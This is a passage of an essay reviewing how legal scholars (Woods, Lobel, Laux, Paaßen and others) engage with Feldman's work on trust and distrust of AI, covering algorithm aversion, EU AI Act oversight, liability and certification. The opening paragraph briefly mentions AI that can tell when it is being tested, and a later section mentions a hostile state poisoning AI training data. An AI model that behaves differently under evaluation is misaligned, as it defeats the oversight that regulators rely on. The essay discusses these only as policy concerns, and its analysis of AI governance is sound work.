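The FDA does its worst work in following up on drugs after approval. AI Now finds that the agency's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. More than 70% of the commitments and reports due on drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late by the end of 2020. A regulator of AI that can tell when it is being tested would have to depend on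 follow-up far more than the FDA does, and would need much stronger powers to make companies do it.

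## How have later legal writers used the essay, and where do they differ from it?

There is little sign that later legal writers have used the essay. Searches for its title turn up the law school's record of it but no work that cites it. Such searches often miss footnotes, so a few citations may exist, but nobody seems to have discussed Feldman's argument at length.

The 2018 essay is easy to confuse with Feldman's 2019 piece in *The Judges' Book* and with the health care article she wrote with Aldana and Kara Stein. Citations of those two works are not evidence of the essay's influence.

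Some later legal writers don't mention the essay where a citation would have been natural. *Liability's Blind Spot*, an article on the *Illinois Law Review*'s website, is about how hospitals can get patients to trust black-box AI, and none of its 71 notes mentions Feldman. Woods, in *Robophobia*, calls his article "the first piece of legal scholarship to address our misjudgment of algorithms head-on", and his introduction doesn't mention her either. e-Discovery Team's *Robophobia* (2022), a review on a legal technology blog, welcomed Woods's article as new four years after Feldman's essay. Woods had searched law journals for work on algorithmic bias and got more than 500 results, only one of which discussed people's bias against algorithms. Feldman's essay may not have come up because she writes about trust and distrust, not bias.

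The writers below therefore seem to have come to the subject independently of Feldman, which makes their work a better test of her ideas than approving citations would be.

### Judging machines more harshly than people

Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, thinks people trust machines too little and that people die as a result. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the governor shut down the company's tests. The governor announced no change of policy in response to crashes involving human drivers, which killed 1,010 people in the state that year.

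These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, since human drivers also covered vastly more miles. Woods gives one comparison by distance. Tesla reported one accident for every 3.34 million miles driven with its semi-autonomous features on, against one crash every 492,000 miles for American cars in general. But Teslas are newer and more expensive than the average car, and Woods concedes in a note that a fairer comparison would use similar cars.

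Woods's better evidence comes from experiments. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who trusted an algorithm lost almost all faith in it as soon as they saw it make a mistake, while human mistakes didn't have this effect. This is close to the sudden loss of confidence that Feldman predicts, and it offers a mechanism that her abstract lacks. But Woods would blame the overreaction, whereas Feldman blames the high hopes people start with.

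If Woods is right, patients who are told that a program misses five tumors in every hundred also need to know how many a radiologist misses. A program that finds 95 deserves their trust if radiologists find 90, but probably doesn't if they find 99. Woods also wants news reports about self-driving crashes to include figures for human drivers over the same period, which would be an easy way to manage expectations.

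His other remedies go far beyond anything in Feldman's abstract. He suggests making machines the default for driving taxis, performing surgery and deciding bail, unless somebody makes a case for using people. He would even consider allowing cars that are 20% worse than human drivers, if wide use would soon make them much better. This fits badly with his own evidence that people abandon a machine after seeing it fail, because they would likely abandon cars that fail more often than human drivers.

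Woods doesn't want blind trust, and he calls bias in favor of machines "no better" than bias against them. Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, is the closest of these writers to Feldman. Her *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust* gives the two errors equal weight. She wants policy to correct both "algorithmic adoration" and aversion, and to aim for a "Goldilocks" mix of trust and skepticism.

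Lobel would use behavioral experiments to find out which error people are making. In one she describes, physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. People had written all of the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as AI-generated. Radiologists rated the same advice lower when it had the AI label. Lobel concludes that laws requiring companies to disclose their use of AI, such as the one Quebec passed in 2021, may unintentionally create aversion to AI.

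She also cites a 2022 Pew survey in which most Americans feared AI and had little confidence in the government's use of it. This seems to conflict with Feldman's expectation that the public would begin with "irrational exuberance". But people can fear AI and still follow every direction from their navigation app, so the survey doesn't show that people rely on AI too little.

### Distrust built into institutions

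The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many that governments use for welfare and migration. The overseer's job differs from that of Feldman's outside reviewer, who might find that a welfare program makes too many mistakes overall. An overseer can intervene when the program is about to cut off a particular family's benefits.

That works only if the overseer does the job well. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that people are unreliable in this role because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He finds that the Act addresses competence but gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective.

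American courts have had similar trouble. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult risk scores as long as the score wasn't the deciding factor, a safeguard that depends entirely on the judge. Woods cites research by Megan Stevenson, which found that most judges ignored or overruled such scores when deciding whom to release before trial. A judge may also follow a score in just the cases where it is wrong. Woods suggests that some decisions might go better with no human involved, and that a mixture of human and machine can be worse than either alone.

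Laux prefers to design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. A familiar example of institutionalized distrust is the company that requires two signatures on a large check. It isn't accusing anybody of theft, and the rule works whether or not the two people like each other. A welfare office could similarly have a second official recheck a sample of the overseer's decisions. (The examples are illustrations, not Laux's.)

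Requiring checks by rule is a useful addition to Feldman's account. In her scenario, members of the public feel the distrust, and they may feel it at the wrong time or about the wrong thing. A rule can make officials check a system even when everybody is happy with it. It can also make somebody check the outside reviewers, which at least partly answers Dwork and Minow's worry about monitors whom nobody trusts.

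The rule still has to give the overseer real power. *The contractual vacuum*, a 2026 article on how governments buy AI, says overseers should have authority, competence, access to the relevant information and the ability to suspend the system or depart from its output. Without that information, oversight risks becoming "a ritual rather than a safeguard". It isn't yet clear how Europe's version will work, because the revised deadline for these high-risk systems is 2 December 2027.

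### When an approved system still deserves distrust

Suppose a health insurer uses a program to predict a customer's health and charges her more if it predicts illness. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that she may be right to distrust the program even though independent agencies have certified it. The insurer profits from overestimating her risk, she can't see how the program works, and perhaps no machine should make such an important decision.

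They draw more on philosophy and psychology than on law, but they challenge Feldman more directly than any of the lawyers do, because their customer already has the outside review that Feldman recommends.

They add that the insurer's incentive can justify distrust even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone. This seems too strong. If a reviewer has compared the scores with the illnesses that customers later developed and found that the scores weren't inflated, a customer should probably believe her score. Her better objection is that if she is likely to get ill, a more accurate program will more reliably pick her out for a higher premium. Outside review can show whether the prediction is sound, but somebody else, such as a legislature, has to decide whether insurers may use it to set prices.

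So the goal can't only be to match trust to a system's reliability, because it also matters what the system is reliable at and for whom. Woods accepts a version of this when he says that nobody could blame people for distrusting even a useful Facebook algorithm, given how the company has treated its users.

Paaßen and colleagues also use the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between risks, which people take by their own decisions, and dangers, which happen to them. The insurer takes a risk when it buys the program, but the customer only faces a danger. On this view it makes little sense to ask for her trust, since she never decided to rely on the program.

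Recent psychology suggests that people can both trust and distrust the same system, although many researchers treat the two as opposite ends of one scale. This finding fits the title of Feldman's essay, which names both. A doctor might trust a program on X-rays of adults, because its developers trained it on those, and distrust it on X-rays of children. Aiming for both in this way is more precise than Feldman's advice to "tolerate the ambiguity" between two extremes.

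Paaßen and colleagues raise the objection that healthy distrust will keep people from using good systems. They reply that some delay is worth it after so many cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft. Woods would reasonably want to count the patients who get a worse diagnosis in the meantime.

Paaßen and colleagues admit that individual distrust also has limits. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis is relying on her own experience, which most patients don't have. A welfare applicant may have to go along with a program she distrusts because she would otherwise get no welfare. They conclude that institutions and regulators must share the responsibility, which brings them somewhat closer to Feldman's position.

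### Safe systems that people still don't trust

The opposite problem is that people may not trust a system that deserves it. *Liability's Blind Spot*, by an assistant professor at National Chung Cheng University in Taiwan, separates trustworthiness, a quality of the AI, from trust, which exists only in the patient's mind. The threat of damages may push companies to make AI safer, but this improves trustworthiness at best, and patients may not trust the AI any more than before.

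The article gives the example of a passenger getting into a car that she knows is defective. Knowing that somebody will be liable if it crashes won't make her trust it more. This is true, but the example is a little unfair because she already knows the car is unsafe. Liability is more likely to reassure people who don't know whether a product is safe, and most patients don't know whether AI is.

The article also argues that liability can reduce trust. Large damages attract news coverage, which makes the technology look dangerous. Patients may also suspect that doctors and companies have set up the AI to avoid lawsuits rather than to give the best care.

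In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) find a similar gap in European law. They argue that the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable, and doubt that this will lead citizens to trust it. All this supports Feldman's view that the law has to deal with people's expectations as well as the machines. It also gives her reason for caution, because outside review may improve the machines without changing many people's minds about them.

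*Liability's Blind Spot* is more hopeful about certification, which is a form of outside review. The author admits a certificate, too, only measures trustworthiness, but thinks it gives people a reason to trust without making them think of accidents. The evidence is that shoppers tend to prefer products with labels. This is only mildly encouraging, because choosing a brand of coffee is very different from choosing a surgeon.

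The article's more interesting suggestion is that hospitals and AI companies copy aviation's "just culture." After a plane crash, investigators focus on finding the cause and preventing another crash, and leave compensation to insurance or an industry fund. Pilots and crew have less reason to lie, because telling the truth won't bring them extra punishment.

Feldman's abstract is about getting trust right before something goes wrong, while just culture is a plan for responding afterwards. Aviation also makes Dietvorst's experiments somewhat less worrying. Passengers know that planes sometimes crash and that computers do much of the flying, yet they keep buying tickets in record numbers. Public confidence in an automated system can evidently survive some terrible failures, at least when the system is very safe overall.

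### Feldman's later view: labels for content

In *Robin's Rules of Order for AI*, Feldman still writes about trust, but her focus shifts from AI systems to what people see on their screens. Her first rule is to distinguish present dangers from distant ones, and the present danger that worries her most is people misusing AI. She imagines a hostile state showing young Americans slightly different deepfakes to see which ones work. The state also poisons AI training data by artificially boosting the information it wants the systems to absorb. In her 2018 scenario, corrupted data caused an emergency that led to distrust, whereas here the attacker targets public opinion directly.

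Feldman worries less about distant dangers, and she cites the year 2000 problem as an example. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and experts feared that elevators, flights and cash machines would stop at midnight. After an enormous effort by government and industry, barely anything happened. Feldman concludes that people can prevent a disaster they foresee if they start early and cooperate. The example is rather convenient, since the programmers knew what the fault was and exactly when it would cause failures.

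Feldman's second rule is "It's All About Verification". She doubts that the industry's scattered tools will give people enough assurance about where content comes from, so she looks to the FDA and private seals of approval as models. She believes that truth exists, but she wants to judge it for herself rather than have anyone rule on it.

Verifying the source of content is a smaller job than the FDA's regulation of medicines, because the FDA can keep a medicine off the market. Feldman's phrase "nutrition content" suggests a food label, which tells buyers what a product contains but doesn't stop them from buying it. Lobel's radiologists, who rated good advice lower because of its label, are a reason for caution. In an emergency like the one in the 2018 essay, proof that a statement came from the health agency would help only people who still believed the agency, though it would make the agency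 harder to impersonate.
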